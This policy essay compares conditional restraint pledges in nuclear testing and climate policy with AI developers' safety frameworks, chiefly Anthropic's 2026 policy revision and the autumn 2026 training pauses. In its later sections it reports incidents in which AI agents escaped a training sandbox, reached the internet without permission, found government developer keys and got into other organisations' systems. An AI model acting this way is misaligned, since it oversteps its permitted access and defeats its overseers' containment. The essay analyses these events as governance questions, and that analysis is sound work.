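The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. They relied on public statements, each with its own conditions.

| Date | Who | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1958 | Soviet Union | Stop testing | Might resume if the United States and Britain kept testing |
| August 1958 | United States | Stop for one year from the start of negotiations | The other nuclear powers agree to negotiate, and the Soviet Union does not resume testing |
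| August 1959 | United States and Britain | Extend the suspension to 31 December 1959 | No new condition announced |
| August 1959 | Soviet Union | Not resume testing | Nobody else does |
| December 1959 | United States | Announce any resumption in advance | None; it considered itself free to test |

The first Soviet promise to stop nuclear testing did not last. President Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union had just finished an exceptionally intense series of tests and was now asking others to stop. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1958) contrasted the "bold headlines" about a halt with the "small type" that allowed tests if the United States carried out a series it had already announced. The United States went ahead with its series that spring and summer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

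Experts from both sides, meeting in Geneva, concluded in August that a system for monitoring a test ban was technically possible. The next day, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered the one-year suspension, with annual renewals if an inspection system was working and the parties were making progress on wider arms control. The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October, after a last-minute American series in Nevada. TIME's *the atom nuclear tests stop* reported one of their conditions, that the Soviet Union set off no explosion that Western monitors could detect, which made the trigger something they could observe.

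The Soviet Union met that trigger within days by testing at a new site. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, issued on 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) said the tests relieved the United States of "any obligation under its offer". But he continued the suspension "for the time being" and hoped the Soviet Union would join it. The Soviet Union then stopped, and none of the three tested again until September 1961. If Eisenhower had immediately resumed testing, as he had the right to do, the moratorium might have ended in its first week.

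The negotiations went badly, mainly because the two sides disagreed about whether seismic instruments could reliably identify underground explosions. The American promise expired at the end of 1959, but the United States still did not test.

France had not joined the moratorium and exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. It carried out three more tests by April 1961. TIME had described the Soviet pledge of August 1959 as a promise not to test until somebody else did. On that wording, the first French test released the Soviet Union from its promise, but the Soviet Union waited more than 18 months before resuming tests on 1 September 1961. It cited the French tests among its reasons, though it resumed less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks. The Soviet series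 included the largest nuclear explosion ever, on 30 October.

Preparing such a large series takes months, and the French tests were no longer new by then. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure on both sides to test. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground tests, which had caused the dispute over detection.

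The moratorium shows that a party does not always abandon restraint as soon as a trigger permits it. The United States had a valid reason to resume testing in November 1958 but did not, while the Soviet Union waited to use its reason until it wanted to test. Similarly, a developer with a lowering clause could overlook a rival's brief lapse, or cite an old one when its own safeguards became expensive. A time limit would reduce the second risk. For instance, a rival's lapse could count only if the developer invoked the clause within three months and the lapse was still ongoing.

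### The European Union's offer of 30%

In March 2007 the EU's leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They also offered to cut emissions by 30% as part of a global agreement if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately, given their responsibilities and abilities.

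The leaders did not define "comparable". In January 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed four criteria: a country's ability to pay, its potential to cut emissions, what it had already done, and its population trends. These were reasonable, but a country could score well on one and badly on another, and no outside body had the power to decide how to weigh them.

The choice of starting year alone could change how the pledges ranked. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17% from their 2005 level, but its emissions had grown since 1990, while Europe's had fallen. The 1990 figures are approximate.

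| Target for 2020 | Compared with 1990 | Compared with 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, unconditional | 20% lower | 14% lower |
| EU, conditional | 30% lower | 25% lower |
| United States | 4% lower | 17% lower |

The American offer was far weaker than even the EU's unconditional target when measured from 1990, but slightly stronger when measured from 2005. Europeans could object that the later date ignored their earlier cuts, and Americans could reply that part of those cuts came from the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe after 1990. As in the dispute over baselines for marginal risk, each side could pick the starting point that made its own pledge look stronger.

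The Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 produced voluntary pledges instead of the binding global agreement that the EU wanted. In May 2010 the Commission concluded that the conditions for raising the EU's emissions-cut target from 20% to 30% had not been met. It estimated that the recession had reduced the yearly cost of the 20% target in 2020 from €70 billion to €48 billion, and that a 30% target would cost about €81 billion. Ministers from Britain, France and Germany argued for moving to 30% anyway, but Poland and much of heavy industry opposed it, and the EU never adopted the higher target.

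By 2014, the EU's emissions were more than 20% below the 1990 level. In 2020 they were about 31% below, partly because of the pandemic. The EU had therefore spent years offering a cut close to what happened without a deal, which probably made the offer less valuable to other countries.

Most of the effect of the EU's climate pledge came from its unconditional target, which governments wrote into law in 2009 with a tighter carbon market and national limits. The conditional target remained an offer. When the parties could not agree on what counted as comparable effort, the EU stayed at 20% by default. Anthropic's matching clause has a similar default, so what the company has promised to do alone matters more than a reader of the clause might think.

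Australia's emissions pledge shows that a government can decline to adopt a higher target even when its official adviser thinks the condition for it has been met. Australia had promised to cut emissions by 5% from the 2000 level by 2020, and by 15% or 25% if other countries did enough. In 2014 its Climate Change Authority, a statutory advisory body, concluded that the conditions for going beyond 5% had been met and recommended at least 15%. The government was free to ignore this advice and kept the 5% target.

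### Conditional pledges under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate pledge, and many developing countries have promised one emissions cut unconditionally and a larger one if they get help. In *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (2020), Pauw, Castro and colleagues found that most countries' pledges included conditions, usually about finance, technology or training, and that countries often left the details unclear.

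A country that makes its Paris pledge conditional on money for solar plants is saying what it can afford, whereas a lowering clause in an AI policy depends on what a competitor does. The Paris pledges are therefore better evidence about how conditional promises work in general than about competition.

The conditional pledges are more ambitious on paper. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in its *Emissions Gap Report 2024* that the unconditional pledges would cut global emissions in 2030 by 4% from the 2019 level, and the conditional ones by 10%. It projected warming of 2.8°C this century if countries met only their unconditional pledges, and 2.6°C if they met both.

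It is much harder to tell whether the conditions raised ambition, because nobody can observe what a country would have promised if it had been allowed only one number. Some governments may have offered more because they could attach a condition, while others may have lowered their unconditional pledge to strengthen their case for aid. The six-point difference will also lead to actual cuts only if donors provide the money and recipients follow through. There is evidence that conditions produced larger promises, but not that they produced larger reductions.

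An experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels suggests that the form of a reciprocal promise affects how much people cooperate. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021), people with different costs and benefits negotiated contributions to a shared good. They cooperated more when they negotiated one commitment that applied equally to everyone than when each made an individual commitment, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. The common commitment also led to more cooperation than a package tailored to each participant. Both results held whether or not the experimenters enforced the agreements, though enforcement helped.

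When all participants commit to the same number, they do not have to argue over whether their commitments are comparable. AI developers could similarly agree on a maximum percentage of dangerous requests that a model may answer in a standard test. They would find it harder to agree on one number for protection against theft or loss of control.

### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

Governments could usually see more of what their rivals were doing than AI developers can. A battleship is enormous and takes years to build, and American monitors detected the Soviet nuclear tests of November 1958 within days. But Japan hid the true size of its new battleships, and the 1936 naval treaty relied on countries' own reports, with no right to inspect each other's shipyards. Small underground nuclear explosions were also hard to distinguish from earthquakes. A rival's unreleased AI model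 is even harder to observe because it produces no shock wave and can sit on the same computers as ordinary products.

Because the naval powers limited ships by tonnage, they could agree on 45,000 tons when the 35,000-ton limit failed. AI safeguards have no common scale, so companies would find it hard to agree on a slightly weaker standard that still constrained them all.

Three countries signed the 1936 treaty and three took part in the moratorium, yet one outsider was enough to cause problems in each case. Restraint in AI would require many more parties to cooperate, because there are many capable developers, some of which have published no safety framework.

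A navy facing 16-inch guns could defend itself better with 16-inch guns of its own, but a developer that weakens its biology filters to match a rival protects nobody from the rival's model. The naval comparison fits decisions to resume a paused training run better, because resuming may at least hold back a careless rival.

The treaty's formal procedure slowed escalation in a way that no AI company's policy does. A signatory had to give its reasons to governments that could question them, and then wait three months. That was short compared with the roughly four years it took to build a battleship, but in AI the whole decision can take less time. OpenAI took 27 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity to releasing it.

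But formality doesn't explain everything, since the test moratorium had no treaty and still outlasted the American promise by 20 months. Each government knew the other could detect a large test and answer it quickly. AI companies could copy some of the treaty's procedure without a treaty. A developer that wanted to use a lowering clause could publish its reasons, give the rival 30 days to correct its safeguards or dispute the finding, and state in advance how far its own safeguards would fall.

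## Anthropic's withdrawal of its unilateral pause commitment

A company can drop a commitment in its own policy by rewriting the policy. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer required the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The 2024 footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless, but the company removed that clause without using it.

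### What changed and what stayed

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a public promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, the stricter standards became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic promised to delay only in certain scenarios involving competitors, which are listed in Appendix A. Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME report.

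| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are missing | Restrict the model or pause, unless Anthropic lowers the requirement | No general duty to pause |
| Present protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the industry |
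| A model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No separate threshold |
| Public risk assessment | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models |
| Future safeguards | Whatever would keep the risk acceptable | Non-binding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
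| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | A published review if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic redacts it heavily |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and withdrew promises about later, more dangerous models. It also took on new disclosure duties. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, it must publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. Most staff can read the unredacted Risk Reports, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important.

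Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly complete report and may publish criticism of both the report and its redactions. Reviews become mandatory only when models reach a very high level of capability, but Anthropic began trial reviews before then. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends delaying the requirement in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on LessWrong. He argues that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage, because Anthropic could not easily rebut public criticism that relied on confidential details, and that few suitable organizations are free of ties to Anthropic's staff.

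By 2 April, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both goals were much easier to meet than making model weights safe from a hostile government.

### Anthropic's reasons

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

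The company's announcement gives a fuller explanation. Anthropic (2026) names three difficulties:

- **Ambiguous evidence.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
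- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on safety and had come to put more weight on competitiveness and growth.
- **Requirements that one company could not meet.** The research organization RAND had judged its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

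Karnofsky emphasizes flaws in the old policy's design more. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could not secure its models against state-backed attackers in that time without something like a pause, possibly one lasting years. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to one.

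Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not regard the race as a coordination problem at all. He believes some companies close behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, whatever anyone promised. If he is right, conditional promises can do little to restrain those companies. He therefore expects little good or harm from Appendix A, which he describes as a signal of intentions.

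### Amending the policy instead of invoking the clause

Anthropic appears never to have invoked its lowering clause. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, one developer pausing while careless rivals continue, has not yet arisen. In his post, Karnofsky also answers a reader's question about why the company did not wait until it had to invoke its "escape clause", which implies that it had not already done so. None of the policy's recorded changes mentions a rival's weaker safeguards.

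Karnofsky gives two reasons for not waiting. Staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, one for the old policy's very demanding safeguards and one for the Roadmap's more achievable goals. He also doubted that invoking the clause would cause useful public alarm. He expected other developers to conclude that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient, and that nobody would react. Williams and Freund add that relying on the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.

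Anthropic could not have lowered its required safeguards under the footnote without amending its policy, so that route would have gone through the same people as an ordinary amendment, with additional requirements.

| | Lowering safeguards under the 2024 footnote | Rewriting the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | None |
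| Approval | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |
| Publication | The new text, before it takes effect | The same |
| Admission about risk | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models | None required |
| Lobbying | Anthropic must invest significantly in making the case for US regulation | None required |

Anthropic had already relaxed parts of its policy by amendment. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger safeguards, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the relevant dangers did not call for that protection. That may well be right, but Anthropic was able to make the change without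 a competitor acting carelessly first.

A written exit affects a company's conduct only if using it does the company less harm than amending the promise. Suppose keeping a promise would cost a company $3 billion. If amending it would cost $1 billion in lost trust, the company will amend it with or without an exit clause. If amending it would cost $5 billion, the company will keep the promise unless an exit clause lets it back out for less than $3 billion. Karnofsky expected that invoking Anthropic's clause would look worse than a principled revision, so the clause gave the company no easier way out.

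A lowering clause may therefore matter most for the disclosures it requires. Version 3.0 moved similar disclosures into the Risk Reports. This is an improvement in one respect, because Anthropic has to publish the reports on a schedule, whereas the footnote required nothing until the company used it.

Amending the policy still took effort. Karnofsky, who began pushing for the new version in February 2025, rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time. But the delay came from the company's own deliberations, and no outsider could have blocked the change.

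### Whether the promise was ever unconditional

Karnofsky's post set off a long argument about what Anthropic had promised. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. He quoted an older exchange in which somebody complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, had called the complaint lazy and answered that the conditions were "very clear" and appeared in bold type on the second page.

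Hubinger responded that he had only described the policy's existing limits and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka compared this to a website operator who assures a worried user that the site's privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The two had also set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause, which Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance of. By April 2026 the market stood near 0%, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

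Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." But he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important decisions because of those promises.

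Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more, writing that the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments. He said this showed poor judgment, including his own. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that the promise had played some part in recruitment. On regulation, he said the purpose had been to show that such commitments worked, so that governments would write them into law.

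Every version of the policy allowed amendments, so the promise was never permanent. But the 2023 version, which Hubinger was quoting, made an exception only for extreme emergencies, and the promise did not depend on ordinary rivals until the October 2024 footnote. Version 3.0 overlooks that footnote when it describes the previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Outsiders can hardly be blamed for understanding the old promise as unconditional when Anthropic itself described it that way.

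### How critics and supporters judged the change

Mowshowitz regards the change as a broken promise, though he thanks Anthropic for announcing it before the company had to make a decision under the old rule. He objects that people relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. However, he does not think Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would. He now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent, and wants Anthropic's staff to say they are "intending" to do something instead of "committed" to it.

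He also sees a pattern, because many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and the company did little to correct them before advancing it. When these people later worried about this, employees pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the real commitment.

Mowshowitz also identifies a change in substance. Under the footnote, a rival had to pass a dangerous threshold first, or be about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross one. That reading is generally right, but Appendix A can still require a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead in automating AI research.

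The withdrawal could also weaken other companies' promises. In the earlier assurance game, a developer without an exit needed to be at least 50% confident in its rival's restraint. If its confidence fell from 60% to 40% after the company best known for caution withdrew its commitment, it would start racing, even though its rival's intentions had not changed. Karnofsky argues that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy anyway, so admitting this does little harm. On that view, other developers had been too confident in their rivals' restraint, and Anthropic corrected the mistake. But even a mistaken belief in rivals' restraint can keep developers from racing if enough of them share it.

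The LessWrong user aysja objected to Karnofsky's point about pressure. Aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempted staff to understate risks, this cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, and that the company had responded by removing the consequences. Karnofsky replied that the pressure was psychological and did not come from executives. Removing the consequences probably makes honest assessment easier, but it also means the assessment has less effect on what the company does. Because the policy no longer has a fixed point at which development stops, Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

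Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI at first took a rather negative view of Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, mainly because it made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken the old promise, it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, but it will not face the same reaction if it admits to an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then justifies deployment there.

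They became more positive after studying the details. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and the footnote had made the promise conditional. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and no other frontier company explained its decisions in as structured a way as Anthropic did in its Risk Reports. On balance, they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

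Their remaining concerns are mostly about who checks Anthropic's work, since it sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing for its safety goals or require board approval to deploy models above a certain capability level, neither of which would depend on what rivals do. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

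Anthropic's defenders say the policy had to change because circumstances had changed. Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" and that the new commitments were still somewhat meaningful, particularly on transparency. Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for biological weapons, but attributes this mainly to a public goal that leadership supported, and less to the threat of a pause.

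If collective action is the problem, though, Anthropic should be pressing harder for a collective solution. Williams and Freund think it has done less on regulation than its own argument calls for. When Karnofsky cited a lack of political will, I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter on his post, replied that Amodei could help create that will by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable.

### Testing the case against a lone pause

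Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development and the world would be less safe, but either claim could be false.

Other developers would probably not stop just because Anthropic did. Karnofsky expects that a lone pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. The most capable company still developing models would then set the pace, and it might not be the least careful one. It would most likely be OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which both have safety frameworks. A careless company would gain the lead only if it was already close to the front or the pause lasted long enough for it to catch up. The premise that the least careful company would set the pace is therefore much stronger for the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared than for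 one of a few weeks.

Several kinds of evidence would count against this premise. Rivals might slow down after a developer paused, perhaps because they had less reason to hurry. The company that took the lead might have safeguards as good as Anthropic's. Or Anthropic might pause for a month or two and keep its position, customers and staff. The delays later in 2026 offer a first chance to look for such evidence.

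The second premise requires a comparison between the danger from Anthropic's new models, which a pause removes, and the danger from other developers' models, which a pause may increase. Kaplan told TIME that it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". That assumes Anthropic adds no risk of its own, which is least plausible for loss of control.

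Suppose three other developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic, being more careful, has a 1% chance. The total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98³, or about 6.8%. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 5.9%. A pause would increase the total risk only if losing Anthropic's research and influence raised each rival's risk above about 2.3%, an increase of roughly a sixth. If Anthropic's own risk were also 2%, each rival's risk would have to rise by about a third.

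Anthropic can point to some influence of this kind. It notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, that some companies built similar filters against biological weapons, and that governments later required developers to publish frameworks. But rivals that follow Anthropic's example may also follow it in weakening commitments. The premise would look false if rivals made little use of Anthropic's safety research, if its researchers could do most of that work on existing models during a pause, or if Anthropic's models caused serious incidents that rivals' models did not.

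A pause could also change what governments do. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of danger that might have encouraged collective action. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic will probably lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince others that they are dangerous, so an early pause would look like a false alarm. He adds that a proposal to stop competing is most credible when it comes from the developer in the lead. If a leading developer stopped and a government tightened its rules or a rival agreed to negotiate as a result, that would be evidence against his view.

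One commenter on Karnofsky's post compared the old promise to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after an attack may achieve nothing, but a credible threat to retaliate can prevent the attack. Similarly, a believable promise to pause might have discouraged companies from racing. An important weakness in the comparison is that retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause may help a careless rival. The promise could have influenced companies that wanted to follow Anthropic's example, but it gave companies that wanted to overtake Anthropic little reason for restraint.

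Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right under circumstances that might plausibly arise. He has described them in a private document, which he says he may publish, but he does not trust himself to define them well enough for a commitment. If he published the document, outsiders could at least check whether those circumstances had arisen.

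## Delays and pauses in autumn 2026

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause alone, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training in September. Neither company presented its decision as part of a deal with rivals, so these decisions can help test whether developers hold back only when their competitors do.

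### Whether Anthropic had a duty to delay

Anthropic announced the finding in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions. In the first, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until after it had happened. By 2 November, it had added that it had missed such an acceleration before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later, it said it had met the threshold. It based this finding on its expectations for later models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on anything it had seen in current models. It also deleted a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

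It is unclear from the filing whether this activates Appendix A, the part of Anthropic's policy that can require a delay. That depends on Anthropic's models, its lead over its rivals and their safeguards. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

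Appendix A requires a delay only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, which is the policy's term for a model that crosses the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model at the time, is dated the day before the filing. It says that the company doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

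The drafting leaves a gap because the test Anthropic relied on measures the pace of progress across several models, so passing it does not show which of them is highly capable. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give a timeline for them. Still, Anthropic probably satisfies this condition. The lead clause covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, and it would be odd for the company to declare the threshold met because of future models and then argue that those models were too far off to count.

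Anthropic is much less likely to be clearly ahead. Amodei wrote on 30 November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced on LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The lead clause applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and a gap of a few months is closer to evidence of the opposite. Even if the clause applied, it might require only a short delay. If Anthropic were three months ahead and regarded two months as the smallest significant lead, it would have to delay for at most one month, less than the delay it chose.

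The matching clause requires strong evidence that every close rival has a convincing case that it has contained catastrophic risk. OpenAI had stopped training in September because it wanted more safeguards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta had also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its test environment. Anthropic could hardly claim strong evidence that all its rivals were careful. It had also reported four cases of its own models getting into other organizations' systems.

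Anthropic therefore seems to be in a close race with rivals whose safeguards it can't vouch for. This is the only combination of conditions under which Appendix A doesn't require a delay. If so, Anthropic delayed its next model even though it hadn't committed to doing so.

The finding matters more for the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do. Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", it intends to record critical development work and use AI to look for insider threats, including from its own AI systems. It also aims to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programs combined. The filing gives no date for completing these plans.

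### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei had published a three-step proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, earlier in the autumn. Under the proposal, companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation and listed the actions Anthropic had already taken, which it described as "voluntary and unilateral".

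The measure that drew the most attention was Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that include alignment. Models already on sale are unaffected.

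Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because it found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It delayed some launches until it could improve the classifiers. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both decisions but treats the six weeks as a release delay, when they apply to a model that Anthropic has not started to train.

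Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves. If a company produced such a model every 60 days and needed each one to build the next, the wait would stretch the cycle to 74 days, 23% longer. That is an upper limit, because researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait.

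Under the legislation Amodei proposes, the wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. In the same example, the cycle would become 2 to 2.5 times as long. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. He discusses slowing the frontier itself, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of more capable models until safeguards catch up. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards.

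The table separates what each company did alone from what it wants everyone to do. It includes OpenAI's measures for comparison.

| Measure | What ends or limits it | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security | No |
| Anthropic pauses general releases of new frontier models | Better misuse filters | No |
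| Anthropic limits internal use of a frontier model | More testing, monitoring and controls | No |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Two weeks per model, as an experiment | No |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days | An agency could extend it | Yes, it needs a law that binds every frontier company |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | OpenAI's confidence that it has additional safeguards | No |
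| OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence | Limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve | Yes, other developers would have to agree |

The measures each company took alone are either short or end when that company decides. For anything longer or harder to reverse, both companies want rules that also bind their competitors.

Amodei still rejects a full stop. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the technology has great benefits. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he does not make this depend on whether rivals would stop too. He says this in an essay, however, and the company's policy contains no such rule.

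### OpenAI's September pause

Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI paused training its latest models on Friday, 25 September. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. One group of agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Another found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

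On 30 November, OpenAI gave a more specific reason for the pause. It said it had stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes an internal model that got around security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission.

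OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. This has the form of an if-then commitment, because the reason for stopping and the condition for resuming both concern OpenAI's own systems. The pause was the company's second halt in three months, after one that followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

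OpenAI stopped instead of invoking its marginal risk section, even though competitors had disclosed similar failures that summer. Those failures might not have met the section's conditions, but a company that wanted an excuse to continue could have cited them.

In its post, OpenAI says it paused "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Outsiders can see little of this competitive harm. Four days after the pause, OpenAI announced a large set of products at its developer conference. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But Altman said the company would delay its public share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected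 safety and investors' demands to conflict.

The fundraising came too soon to show whether the pause hurt OpenAI's position, but it suggests that a leading developer can stop training its best models without investors' confidence immediately collapsing. Fear of such a collapse was one reason Anthropic argued against pausing alone.

### The two principles of 30 November

Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that in September Altman responded to calls for slower development by backing safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, while saying that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that the company must continue to build smarter AI but should limit how capable superintelligence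 becomes relative to people.

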